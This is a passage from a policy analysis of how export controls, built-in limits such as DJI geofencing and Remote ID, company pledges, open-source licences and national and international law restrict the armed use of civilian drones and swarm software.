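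Prosecutions are a poor measure of how well controls work, because a rise in cases can mean more smuggling or better policing. Prices and delays are more useful because they show whether drones have become harder to get. When the price of farm drones used in combat in Myanmar roughly doubled, partly because of China's restrictions, a resistance group with a fixed budget could buy only about half as many.

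Skydio is a clearer case of delay. In October 2024 China sanctioned the company over sales to Taiwan, which cut off its battery supplier. Skydio rationed batteries to one per drone and expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers. The sanctions worked quickly because Skydio depended on one country for a part it could not easily replace. The company kept making drones, and the sanctions gave it and the US government a strong reason to buy elsewhere.

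Export controls come closest to preventing armed use when one identifiable customer needs a complex product that very few companies make. After the police raid on Yamaha, China's army could no longer expect to get the extra helicopters it reportedly wanted from the company. The controls closed off that supplier but did not stop China from developing its own drones. Export controls also suit large military drones with long ranges and advanced sensors, because few companies make them and each sale is easy to notice.

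Small drones offer almost none of these advantages. Millions are on sale, their motors and batteries have many other uses, and a few dozen are enough to attack a village or a checkpoint. Export controls can still raise the price, add months to a large order or expose a careless buyer. The delay can matter a great deal in a war, because a whole offensive may take place within those months. Controls also fall hardest on the side with less money and fewer friendly governments, which in Ukraine or Myanmar may be the side defending itself.

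Software is even harder to control at a border. Officials can locate a company such as Auterion and inspect its contracts, so a licence requirement can stop it from selling a swarm upgrade to a particular army. The same requirement does little to restrict open-source autopilot code that people in every country already have, or a few freelancers who write their own coordination software with the help of an AI model.

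## Can makers build in limits that hold?

Export controls do little to restrict a drone once it reaches its first buyer, but a limit built into the drone remains when that buyer resells it or uses it in war. Makers can add these design-time restrictions before sale or through a software update. The oldest is geofencing, software that stops a drone or warns its pilot near places marked as forbidden. All these limits work only while the drone runs the maker's software, so they don't affect the FPV drones that workshops in Ukraine assemble from parts.

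How well a restriction works depends on who is using the drone. Casual misusers include the football fan who films a match from above without checking the rules. Criminals with modest skill, such as a gang flying phones into a prison, can buy a drone and follow instructions but can't write software. Organised armed groups, from the Islamic State to national armies, have money, engineers and time. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

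| Restriction | What it does | Casual misuse | Criminals with modest skill | Organised armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced geofencing | Keeps a drone from flying in marked areas | Prevents much of it | Stops some | Little effect |
| Geofencing by warning | Alerts the pilot, who can fly on | Helps those who didn't know the rule | No effect | No effect |
| Remote ID | Broadcasts the drone's identity and position | Makes pilots easy to find | Helps police if the drone still transmits | Little effect, and may expose pilots to an enemy |
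| Activation and registration | Grounds a drone until its owner registers | Deters it | Makes arrest more likely | Brief delay |
| Limits on payload release | Restrict where or how a drone drops its load | Prevents some | Little effect | No effect |
| Cap on linked drones | Restricts how many fly as one fleet | Prevents some | Stops some | Little effect |
| Remote disabling | Lets the maker or an authority ground a drone | Works once someone reports it | Works while the drone stays connected | Possible disruption, often to both sides |
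| AI usage rules | Let a provider refuse help or close an account | Prevents much of it | Removes help they badly need | Delay |

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had formal rules for drones. A geofenced drone compares its satellite position with a stored map of places such as airports and prisons. In early 2015 the company was adding a 15-mile restricted zone around Washington where the motors would not start. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security expert Schneier (2015) compared such restrictions to digital rights management, the software locks publishers use to prevent copying, and predicted that they would fail in the same ways. Later that year DJI added temporary zones, such as those above forest fires. According to Fortune (2015), the new version still blocked flights by default but let users with a legitimate reason unlock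 some areas.

In late February 2017, during the battle for Mosul, geofenced no-fly zones covering large parts of Iraq and Syria appeared in DJI's app. DJI had not announced them. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) attributes the date to Kevin Finisterre, an outside analyst who noticed the change. A DJI spokeswoman would not say whether anyone had requested the zones, and said geofencing "was never intended to enforce laws", according to VICE News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*.

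The Islamic State's drone bombing peaked that spring, with the zones already in place. The timing does not prove the zones useless, since attacks might have been even more frequent without them. Rassler cites a report that the group found ways around a no-fly zone over Mosul, but was unsure whether they worked. The group also had drones it had built itself.

### From blocking flights to warning pilots

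DJI has since replaced its no-fly zones with warnings. The company's own pages give these dates:

- In January 2024 the change began in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France.
- In June 2024 it reached Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg, with the remaining EU countries due to follow in January 2025.
- On 13 January 2025 it began in the United States.
- On 17 November 2025 it began in all remaining international markets, with farm drones to follow from December. DJI (2025) planned to close its service for unlocking zones in early 2026.

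DJI argues that pilots are responsible for obeying the law and that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory but chose not to. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, confirmed that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). DJI also says that geofencing was always meant to educate pilots rather than enforce rules. It said the same in 2017, but geofencing went beyond education when it kept a drone's motors off.

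Critics focused on the places that had lost protection. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of operators of sensitive sites might need to deploy their own defences against drones. It also noted that a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over California only days before the American change. The collision is a good reason to want effective limits, but it happened under the old system, which had failed to prevent it. DJI says it saw no evidence of greater risk in about a year after the change in Europe, though this is the company's own assessment.

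Replacing blocks with warnings probably matters most for careless pilots. Nearly all the pilots FBI agents encounter are careless, so a block that stopped only them could still prevent many illegal flights. A warning helps someone who didn't know the rule, but it doesn't stop someone who knows the rule and wants to take a picture anyway. The change makes little difference to armed groups.

DJI also took less than two years to start the worldwide withdrawal of a safeguard it had built up over a decade. It didn't need anyone's permission because the safeguard was voluntary.

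### Putting a name to a drone

DJI presents Remote ID as a better way to enforce the rules. A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its identity and position during flight, like a number plate that police can read from a distance. An officer at a stadium can use the signal to find a pilot in the car park. Remote ID does not stop the flight, and it helps only if the drone is transmitting and someone is receiving the signal.

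*DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that DJI warned in October 2026 of a pirated copy of its flight app that bypasses both flight bans and remote identification. Such modified software narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled users, because one capable programmer can do the work for many others. Schneier's comparison with copying locks fits this case well.

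China goes further by making flight depend on registration. According to DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024), drones bought and activated since 1 January 2024 cannot take off normally in mainland China unless the owner has registered under a real name. Two compulsory national standards took effect on 1 May 2026. According to China Daily's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025), one requires that drones be inoperable before activation and after deactivation, and the other requires that they continuously transmit their identity, position and speed. Makers must also protect the identification system against tampering, according to Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones*.

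It is too early to judge the results. Caixin Global's *China Mandates Real-Name Registration for Drones to Curb Illegal Flights* (2025) reports that owners of older drones have 12 months to meet the registration rule. The identification standard applies in full only from 1 May 2029, and until then older drones can meet part of it with add-on modules, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*, a paper China submitted to ICAO, the UN aviation body. DJI's take-off lock applies only to flights in mainland China, so it would not hinder a cartel in Michoacán.

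In May 2017, DJI announced a broader activation rule that required owners to log in to its website. If they didn't, their drone would lose its live camera picture and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. Limits that severe would ruin most hobby flights and scouting. But the Islamic State's buyers were already activating drones, sometimes in a different country from where they had bought them. Nobody stopped the drone on its way, though the activation details later helped investigators reconstruct its journey.

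### Limits on loads and fleets

Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers could reduce risk by releasing versions of their work with fewer functions. A drone maker could apply this idea to payloads, for example by selling a delivery drone that can release a parcel only at a registered address. This restriction would prevent some foolish stunts and cause a delivery company little trouble. It would not have affected the Islamic State, which bought camera drones with no release mechanism and added its own. A crop sprayer is harder to restrict, because it has to spray over open ground wherever the farmer works.

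A cap on the number of linked drones would not easily separate combat from civilian uses, because combat swarms can be small. The reported combat missions with Swarmer's software usually involved three drones. A cap low enough to prevent them would also stop a farmer from linking four sprayers, and one high enough for a light show would permit every swarm yet reported in combat. The cap would also have no effect on drones massed without being linked. Checking the identity and purpose of customers who want large fleets seems more practical. Light-show companies could easily pass such a check, and a small gang might not risk it.

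### Switching drones off and stopping sales

In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block drones in Ukraine that users had bought and activated abroad, particularly in Russia, Syria and Lebanon. DroneXL (2022) published the exchange. Fedorov wrote that DJI products had been switched off before, "for instance, war in Georgia". If he meant the 2008 war, that war came five years before DJI introduced geofencing.

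DJI replied that it could not identify and verify users' locations. It also said it could not deactivate individual drones, according to the South China Morning Post. If Ukraine formally asked, DJI would geofence the whole country, but the block would apply to both sides and would miss any drone that had not gone online for the update. The offer suited Ukraine poorly because its own drone users were tracking Russian convoys with DJI products. An off switch for individual drones would have suited Ukraine better, but DJI would have had to decide whose drones to ground. China's new standard requires drones to stop working after deactivation, which amounts to an off switch if officials as well as owners can order it.

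On 26 April 2022 DJI (2022) suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine, which was a business decision rather than a built-in limit. Five days earlier DJI (2022) had restated its policy that it does not sell for military use, opposes attaching weapons to its products and will not customise them for armies. Its distributors agree not to sell to customers who clearly plan military use.

DJI gave more than one reason for suspending business in Russia and Ukraine. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) quotes a spokesman as saying the aim was to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. The official notice mentions only a review of legal compliance, which DJI told reporters included China's export control law, according to *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (Caixin Global, 2022). DJI also faced commercial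 pressure. MediaMarkt, Europe's largest electronics retailer, had removed its products from shelves in March, and an analyst told the South China Morning Post that DJI feared losing sales because of secondary sanctions, mainly in the EU.

The halt did not keep DJI drones out of the war. The Mavic became the standard scout for small units in Ukraine, and buyers could order from countries where DJI was still selling. By November 2022, DJI was stressing that it could not influence how people used its products after it sold them, according to DroneDJ (2022).

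### Promises not to arm robots

On 6 October 2022, six robotics organisations promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them. According to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), they were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, said the company was worried about people making their own armed versions of commercial robots.

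In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signatories promised not to arm their own robots or help others do so, to review customers' plans "when possible", and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They added that they were not objecting to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so their pledge did not oppose armed robots in general.

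A maker can keep this promise while its customers arm the robots. Three months before Unitree signed the letter, a video showed one of its four-legged robots firing a weapon. A Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted the gun, according to Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized* (2022). In May 2024, during an exercise in Cambodia, Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree model. Neither case proves that Unitree broke its promise, since the video came before the letter and an army can buy a robot through a dealer and arm it itself.

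Boston Dynamics has gone further by writing a ban on weapons into its terms. It discusses intended uses with customers before a sale and stays in contact afterwards, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022). This approach suits a company that sells expensive machines to relatively few customers better than one that sells camera drones through shops. It also does not bind rivals such as Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign the letter. Ghost Robotics sells to the United States and allied governments without restricting how they use its robots, and arms makers have fitted guns to some of the robots.

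Skydio has moved away from the position it took in 2020, when it wrote, "We will not put weapons on our drones", and promised to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. The pledge about its own drones covered only weapons that Skydio itself might add. In an interview on 15 June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to let people believe it would also stop the military from arming its drones. The old promise was still online, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026).

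404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* quotes Bry arguing that soldiers who risk their lives should decide how to use a drone, and that terrorists ignore a company's terms. The first point is persuasive in Ukraine, where a ban on weapons could weaken people defending their country. The second is true but has little bearing on police departments and other lawful customers, who sign contracts and can lose their supplier. The digital-rights group EFF takes Bry's remarks as a signal that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with their drones.

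Advice from inside a company can also restrain it, if its managers listen. Axon banned facial recognition on its body cameras after its ethics board raised concerns. But The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board's former chair had "begged" the chief executive not to announce the Taser drone without consulting the board, which was only advisory and could not stop him.

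### AI providers' usage rules

Companies that sell access to AI models use a newer version of the same restriction. Righetti and Boulanin note that major AI and robotics companies already prohibit certain uses through licences and codes of conduct. An AI provider can enforce its rules by monitoring accounts for signs of forbidden work and closing accounts that break the rules.

An AI provider has an advantage over a drone maker because its model runs on computers it controls. It can cut off a single customer, whereas DJI's only offer to Ukraine was to block every DJI drone in the country. Cutting off customers should work well against someone who idly asks for help with a weapon, and it should also hinder criminals with modest skill, who need the most help.

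Skilled groups are harder to stop. Software that avoids collisions or recognises vehicles looks much the same in a rescue project and an attack project, so monitors often have to infer the purpose from other evidence. They may also find out too late. Anthropic banned the Russian freelancers who had used Claude to program an attack swarm, but it could not remove code they had saved. Stricter monitoring would catch more such projects, but it would also mean reading more customers' work and wrongly blocking some harmless robotics projects.

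Account monitoring does not work for models that people download and run themselves. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that the American and Chinese militaries use Meta's Llama models. Meta can set licence conditions, but it cannot monitor how an army uses its copy or switch that copy off.

### What the limits cost

Identification rules give governments a lot of information about lawful pilots. In China, drones must send their identification data directly to a platform run by the aviation regulator, according to LexisNexis. That helps officials trace a dangerous flight near an airport, but it can also help them find someone who filmed a protest.

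A broadcast can also put the pilot in danger. In 2022 Fedorov accused Russian forces of using AeroScope, DJI's system for receiving its drones' signals, to find Ukrainian pilots and strike them. DJI called the allegation "complete nonsense", but it had told Fedorov that all its recent drones broadcast flight information to AeroScope receivers and that this could not be turned off. Pilots were therefore at risk of being located, whether or not Russia had used the system this way.

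Enforced geofencing can delay flights that save lives. DJI says American pilots could get instant official approval to fly near an airport, but then had to apply to the company and wait for a person to review the request. It calls such delays unacceptable for public-safety agencies but does not say how many missions they affected. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, also warned in *Geofencing DJI* (2023) that DJI's zones did not always match the law. A rescue team could have legal permission to fly and still be unable to take off. DJI could have avoided much of this by unlocking zones in advance for emergency services while keeping the blocks for everyone else.

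Built-in limits also give power to the maker's government. If DJI can add a no-fly zone through an update, Chinese officials could order it to add one over a foreign city during a crisis. In June 2026, DJI tried to calm fears about its drones by publishing a security assessment. An American firm had tested two models for five months and found no medium, high or critical risks. The assessment is useful evidence about the software tested, but no test can rule out changes that a government might order in a later update.

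American officials have meanwhile become stricter. In August 2026 the US communications regulator proposed banning DJI drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or aerosol systems, including models it had already approved, according to *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026). Farmers use aerosol systems to spray crops, and rescuers use thermal cameras to find people in the dark.

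Even the Chinese authorities do not rely on built-in limits alone. TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026) reported in November 2026, six months after the new standards took effect, that Beijing had banned people from keeping drones, even if they never flew them.

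## Should open research and software for swarms be restricted?

Any restriction on open research and software has to come before release, because researchers who publish a swarm algorithm and volunteers who give away an autopilot lose most of their control over the work when they release it. By contrast, DJI can change its drones through an update, and Anthropic can close an account.

Righetti and Boulanin, a roboticist and an arms control researcher, argued in January 2026 that their field has hardly discussed that decision. They value openness highly because free papers, code and teaching material let people without a well-funded laboratory enter the field, let scientists repeat each other's experiments, and speed up the development of reliable machines. But openness also saves effort for people who build weapons. Their examples include the Ukrainian attack drones built around Betaflight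 and the military version of the Robot Operating System.

Righetti and Boulanin expect the risk to grow as robots come to rely on large pre-trained models. A model that can already control many kinds of robot takes less engineering to adapt to a new purpose than software written for one machine does.

Preprint servers in biology and medicine, where researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for material that could threaten security or health. Righetti and Boulanin found no such screening in robotics. They think this matters all the more because any motivated person can build an armed robot from open designs and off-the-shelf parts, while few can build a nuclear weapon. But the easy availability of designs and parts also weakens the case for screening, which works best when attackers need knowledge they can't get elsewhere. Someone who can buy a drone and download an autopilot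 loses little when a journal rejects one paper.

### Four proposals

Righetti and Boulanin want universities to teach the risks of misuse within core robotics courses, for example while students design a robot for a particular job. Ethics classes are often separate, and students may see them as unrelated to engineering. Many teachers would need training first, but a university could start on its own.

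They also want funders, journals and professional societies to reward researchers for assessing what others might do with their work. A funder could make an assessment a condition of a grant, and a conference could require one for papers on high-risk applications. Prizes would be easier to introduce because they don't require the whole field to agree.

Righetti and Boulanin's most contentious proposal is to moderate the release of high-risk material. Editors and preprint servers would screen papers, and people who wanted certain code would have to prove their identity and explain what it was for, as customers of gene-synthesis companies already do. Professional societies would sort work into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, and mainstream journals and conferences would refuse work in the unacceptable category. They also suggest keeping a systematic record of real misuse, so that reviewers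 could draw on actual cases instead of imagined ones.

Finally, roboticists would agree on which uses they reject. Developers could prohibit these uses in their terms and withdraw access or updates from anyone who broke them. Six robotics organisations made an early attempt in 2022, when they promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but Righetti and Boulanin consider that promise very narrow.

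Righetti and Boulanin think closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. A laboratory can instead leave out problematic details, release components in stages while watching for misuse, or give the full code only to people it has vetted.

### Scoring a paper and a program

Righetti and Boulanin suggest using a risk matrix, a common engineering tool, to judge how much caution a release needs. An assessor rates the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 (low) to 3 (high), then multiplies the two ratings. The ratings below are illustrative judgements.

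A theoretical paper on flocking might explain how simulated robots can stay together by responding to their neighbours. To misuse it, someone would have to write the software, adapt it to real drones and test it. Developers who have flown a swarm controller on real drones and released it with a manual have already done most of that work.

| Release | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
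| Flocking theory, paper only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flocking theory with simulation code | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested controller and manual, open to everyone | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The same controller, for vetted users only | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A version with fewer functions, for vetted users only | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Maturity accounts for most of the difference in score between the paper and the open controller. Changing the form of release lowers the controller's score from 9 to 6, or to 4 if the developers also remove functions.

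The severity rating depends on what the assessor is measuring. The flocking paper gets a 2 because its own contribution to any harm would be modest. An assessor who considers the worst attack that could draw on it would choose 3, raising the score from 2 to 3. Righetti and Boulanin's grid labels a score of 3 as medium, but the key beneath it counts 3 as low risk, which may need no action. The key also puts 6 in both the medium and high bands, so the controller for vetted users could need either some precautions or drastic ones. These inconsistencies are easy to correct, but they affect the borderline cases, for which people most need a matrix.

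Likelihood is just as hard to rate. If an equally good controller is already public, another one adds little risk. AI models also reduce the work of turning a paper into a program, so a paper that deserves a likelihood rating of 1 today may deserve a 2 next year. The Russian freelancers whom Anthropic banned, for example, had used Claude to write and test most of their swarm's core software.

The score also leaves out benefits, and the controller that scores 9 might also find flood survivors fastest. Righetti and Boulanin want assessors to weigh benefits separately, consult people with different interests and publish their reasons. The matrix is most useful for starting that discussion but cannot settle it, because a score of 6 does not mean twice the danger of a 3.

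### Why open-source licences rarely forbid weapons

A software licence sets the terms on which people may copy and use a program. Under the most widely recognised definition of open source, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a licence may not forbid armed use, because it may not exclude any person, group or field of activity. It may remind users to obey export laws, but it may not make those restrictions part of its own terms. The main aim of the ban on exclusions was to stop developers from shutting out businesses, but it also protects arms companies.

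Developers can still ban armed uses in their software's licence, as long as they don't call the software open source. *Civil Software Licenses*, by Jaeger and Geiger, provides a ready-made clause that bars anyone from using a program in weapons or selling it to organisations with legal authority to use force, such as armies and police. Those organisations may not use the program either, and anyone who builds on it has to keep the clause. Jaeger and Geiger accept that some armies are immune from lawsuits, but they point out that armies usually buy their weapons from companies, which developers may be able to sue.

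That could deter an established arms company, but the Islamic State would ignore a copyright claim. The clause would also block uses that many developers support, such as a police force searching for a missing child or a Ukrainian company building an interceptor drone to protect a city.

Such a clause would be hard to add to existing projects. ArduPilot and Betaflight use version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which lets users ignore added restrictions of this kind. Changing the licence would require agreement from the many contributors who own parts of the code, and earlier versions would remain available under the old licence.

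Few developers have wanted licences with ethical conditions. Lin and Moon examined three such licences when they studied whether licensing could hold back autonomous weapons. The Do No Harm License never reached a stable version, only small projects adopted the Anti-996 License, and about 20 projects used the Hippocratic License. Lin and Moon concluded that a successful licence would need clear wording, legal force and broad support among developers, and that support would be the hardest to get. An American appeals court held in 2008, in a dispute over model-railway software, that breaking an open-source licence's conditions can infringe copyright, so Lin and Moon were too pessimistic in writing that no court had ruled on a breach of such a licence. A licence condition banning military use would still be legally untested.

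Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, opposes bans on particular uses of software on principle. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that states would ignore such bans and that users would have to check hundreds of components for each developer's own list of forbidden uses. He adds that developers have one legitimate form of control, because they decide which functions to write.

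### What the autopilot projects do about weapons

ArduPilot's developers use that kind of control. In their code of conduct (2018), they pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that run the software. They also promise to try to understand what a development is for if they have reason to think it might lead to a weapon. Contributors may not modify the code for weapons or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it, even outside the project. Maintainers can reject contributions and ban people who break these rules.

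The rules bind ArduPilot's developers but not the people who download the software. In the project's forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer explains that the team voted for this policy but can do little more than refuse to support or advertise armed uses. The developer acknowledges that fighters have used ArduPilot in numerous conflicts. Another participant is uneasy that the software supports contests in which drones drop bags of flour, because dropping a bomb poses the same problem. A third defends using ArduPilot to protect civilians.

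The ArduPilot project has since extended its policy to AI coding assistants through a guidelines file that prohibits them from generating code that supports weaponization. This may stop a careless contributor whose assistant reads and follows the file, but someone working on a private copy of the software can delete the file.

The Dronecode Foundation, by contrast, supports military use. It hosts PX4, the autopilot that grew out of Lorenz Meier's student project, and the PX4 documentation lists defence among the software's applications. In May 2026 the foundation began work on a military extension of MAVLink, the message format that many drones and control stations use to communicate. Its *Kicking Off the New MAVLink Military Working Group in Washington, D.C.* describes early plans that cover targeting, arming payloads and coordinating several drones. In the foundation's *MAVLink-M Work Group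 Announcement* (2026), the organisers argue that companies were already adding private military extensions, which would have split the format into incompatible versions.

The Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) reports that engineers from 14 companies tested the extension that July and completed seven working integrations. One of the companies, UVIFY, develops swarm systems for both defence and large-scale entertainment. The extension is compatible with the civilian format, which already runs on more than a million vehicles. The foundation announced the change and invited others to take part, so this is the opposite of creep in Koops's sense.

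Betaflight's developers describe the software on its homepage as a tool for racing and freestyle flying. They do not mention weapons there, or that armies now use the program widely, though a homepage is not a full statement of policy.

Hardware companies can set limits that software projects can't. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* prohibits the company, which makes flight controllers for PX4, from selling products for weapons, military drones or systems that identify targets. Holybro can turn away customers who admit to these uses, but the customers it does sell to may still resell the hardware.

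### The case against restriction

Restrictions on open software often come too late. In *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, Hamill (2025) interviewed Amanda Brock, head of the British open-technology organisation OpenUK, after Ukraine used the open-source autopilot ArduPilot in its attack on Russian air bases. Brock compared restricting open source because of drone attacks to banning knives after a stabbing, and argued that governments should regulate what people do with code. Her argument is close to decisive for ordinary autopilots, because so many people already have copies, but much weaker for a new swarm controller that only its developers have.

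Restrictions can also do the most harm to people with few alternatives. A large power can pay engineers to write private swarm software, while a small country under attack may depend on what is public. Vetting could exclude students and researchers whose universities the reviewers don't know. In the Dronecode Foundation's July announcement, Taneli Poranen of the Finnish defence supplier Artificer Group argues that open standards let the company's products work with allied forces from the start. Poranen has a commercial interest in openness, but large companies that gained from closed systems would also have a commercial interest in restrictions.

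Secrecy may also hide flaws. Brock argues that well-run open projects fix faults faster because many people can examine the code, and Stallman encourages armies to use free software partly so that they can check it for back doors. Righetti and Boulanin are less confident, noting that most users of the Robot Operating System admit they spend too little on security. They cite an attempt to hide a back door in XZ Utils, a small program included in many versions of Linux. An engineer found it in 2024 while investigating slow logins. Public code made the investigation easier, but openness helps only if someone examines the code, and by then the back door had reached some test versions of Linux.

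These are strong arguments against broad restriction, but they don't justify releasing everything without review. Brock says the open-source community leaves judgements about users to lawmakers, but export rules usually exempt code and papers that are already public. If developers leave the decision to lawmakers and the rules exempt whatever they publish, nobody decides whether a particular release is wise.

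A sensible restriction would be narrow. Flocking theory and basic autopilots should stay open, because restricting them would hinder a lot of legitimate work and prevent little misuse. A tested, documented package that both coordinates many drones and guides them to targets deserves a review before release, and perhaps vetting of its users. These checks could delay a small group without specialists, but they would not stop a national army, which can write its own software.

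### European money for dual-use research

Funders could require such reviews, and European funders are paying for more work that needs them. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, began in 2021 with an exclusively civilian focus, while a separate fund paid for defence research. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting Horizon Europe's scheme for start-ups also support dual-use and defence companies. That July it proposed opening the next programme, due to begin in 2028, to dual-use research.

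The Dutch Research Council pays for part of STEADFAST, a swarm project for soldiers and first responders. In this case, a single public research grant supports both military and rescue swarms, though one national project cannot establish a European trend.

A civilian-only rule is crude, because a flood-mapping swarm can pass it and later be used at a border, but it makes applicants state what their work is for. Once a programme also accepts non-civilian work, the stated purpose no longer decides who gets funded, and the terms for releasing software matter more. STEADFAST has a team for ethical, legal and social questions, and Longo's study began as that team's first report. Longo argues that limits on purpose have to be part of a system's design and management from the start. A funder could support this by asking, before awarding a grant, which parts of the software the researchers will publish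 and who will decide.

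## What do national and international law require, and what else is proposed?

National law applies to everyone in the country, including someone who buys a crop-spraying drone second-hand, while a research funder can set conditions only for the projects it pays for. Most drone law is aviation law, which legislators wrote to keep aircraft from hitting each other or falling on people. Legislators have added only a few rules about weapons.

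### National bans on armed drones

In the United States, Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits flying a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without the FAA's authorisation. A dangerous weapon means almost anything that can readily kill or seriously injure someone. Each violation can bring a civil fine of up to $25,000.

The ban has no exception for police, but it does have gaps. The FAA does not regulate indoor flights, so the ban does not apply to the pepper-spray drones that some American schools are installing in their corridors. It also would not have covered the robot that police used to kill a gunman in Dallas, because that robot drove along the ground. It is unclear whether the ban covers a pilot who deliberately crashes an unmodified drone into someone. Ordinary criminal law deals with many such cases. The American who bombed his former girlfriend's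 house in 2019 went to prison for offences involving explosives, guns and an unregistered aircraft.

The European Union restricts what drones may carry or drop, even when the load is not a weapon. Drones in its "open" category, which covers smaller drones that stay in sight and need no permission before a flight, may not carry dangerous goods or drop any material. A farmer who sprays from a drone or a company that drops parcels therefore needs an authorisation. This rule is easier to enforce than a weapons ban because an officer who sees something fall doesn't have to decide how dangerous it was. But EU aviation rules don't cover the armed forces, police or border guards, so whether police may drop tear gas depends on national law.

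China's national drone regulation took effect on 1 January 2024. It lets people fly small drones in designated low-altitude airspace without applying first, but requires approval to carry dangerous goods, drop objects or fly over a crowd. Routine crop spraying is exempt from the rule on dropping objects.

American states disagree about whether police may use armed drones. In 2015 a North Dakota legislator proposed banning all weapons on police drones. After police lobbying, the state banned only lethal weapons, which left officers free under state law to equip drones with Tasers or tear gas. Maine and Virginia forbid police to use weaponised drones. A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023, with support from Boston Dynamics, would cover ground robots too. It would also ban using a robot to threaten or harass someone, even if the robot is unarmed.

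### Rules for one pilot and many drones

In the United States, one person may not fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Light-show companies get waivers routinely. In early 2024 the FAA also let a single pilot fly three heavy crop-spraying drones made by Hylio at once. In August 2025 it proposed a broader rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 drones active and a farming or surveying company up to 25. Companies with larger fleets would need a certificate and face closer supervision.

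These limits apply to the number of drones or pilots, so twenty drones on fixed routes face the same cap as twenty that replan their routes together. A regulator may still ask different safety questions about the two groups.

China's regulation comes closer to regulating a swarm as a whole. It requires approval for "cluster flight", in which one system flies several drones on the same task and links their control data. Ten drones that could each take off without an application therefore need approval to fly together. Because the definition depends on the shared control system, it can cover a light show as well as a true swarm, whose drones make decisions among themselves. The American munitions list described earlier defines swarming more narrowly, but it governs exports, not flights.

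These flight rules mainly protect other aircraft and people on the ground from accidents. None of them addresses how coordination can make drones more coercive. One police drone over a demonstration can watch a street, while thirty that share their camera feeds could follow many of the marchers home. A rule applied to each drone separately would not account for that difference.

### How the laws of war apply to a converted drone

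The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, do not ban drones, whether built for military or civilian use. A hobby quadcopter that drops a grenade is subject to the same rules as a mortar. Fighters must aim only at military targets, take precautions to spare civilians and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

Using a civilian drone for military purposes also changes whom and what the enemy may lawfully attack. A farm drone that carries ammunition to a front line becomes a military target. A civilian who flies a camera drone to direct artillery loses protection from attack while doing so.

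These rules bind armed groups as well as states. Myanmar's resistance and the Islamic State could not join the Geneva Conventions, but the basic rules for civil wars apply to every side. They apply to a drug cartel only if it is organised enough, and the fighting intense enough, to count as an armed conflict. Otherwise, the cartel's bombings are ordinary crimes, and police who respond must follow human rights law, which allows them to kill only to protect life. The distinction also affects the use of tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a method of warfare but permits for law enforcement. Dropping it from a drone may therefore be legal at a protest but illegal in combat.

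Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, member states must review the legality of each new weapon. This is easier to do for an aircraft that a ministry spends ten years buying than for drones whose designs are altered by their units within weeks. A new battery should not require a new review, but an update that lets the software choose targets should.

Attackers also have to verify their targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this means checking the particular person or object, not just its general type. If a person selects the target beforehand, all of this verification can be done before launch. If a swarm finds its own targets, the people who launched it have to rely on software to do some of the checking in flight.

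### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

For more than ten years, governments have discussed whether weapons that choose their own targets need new law. They have done so mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, but they decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. They last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

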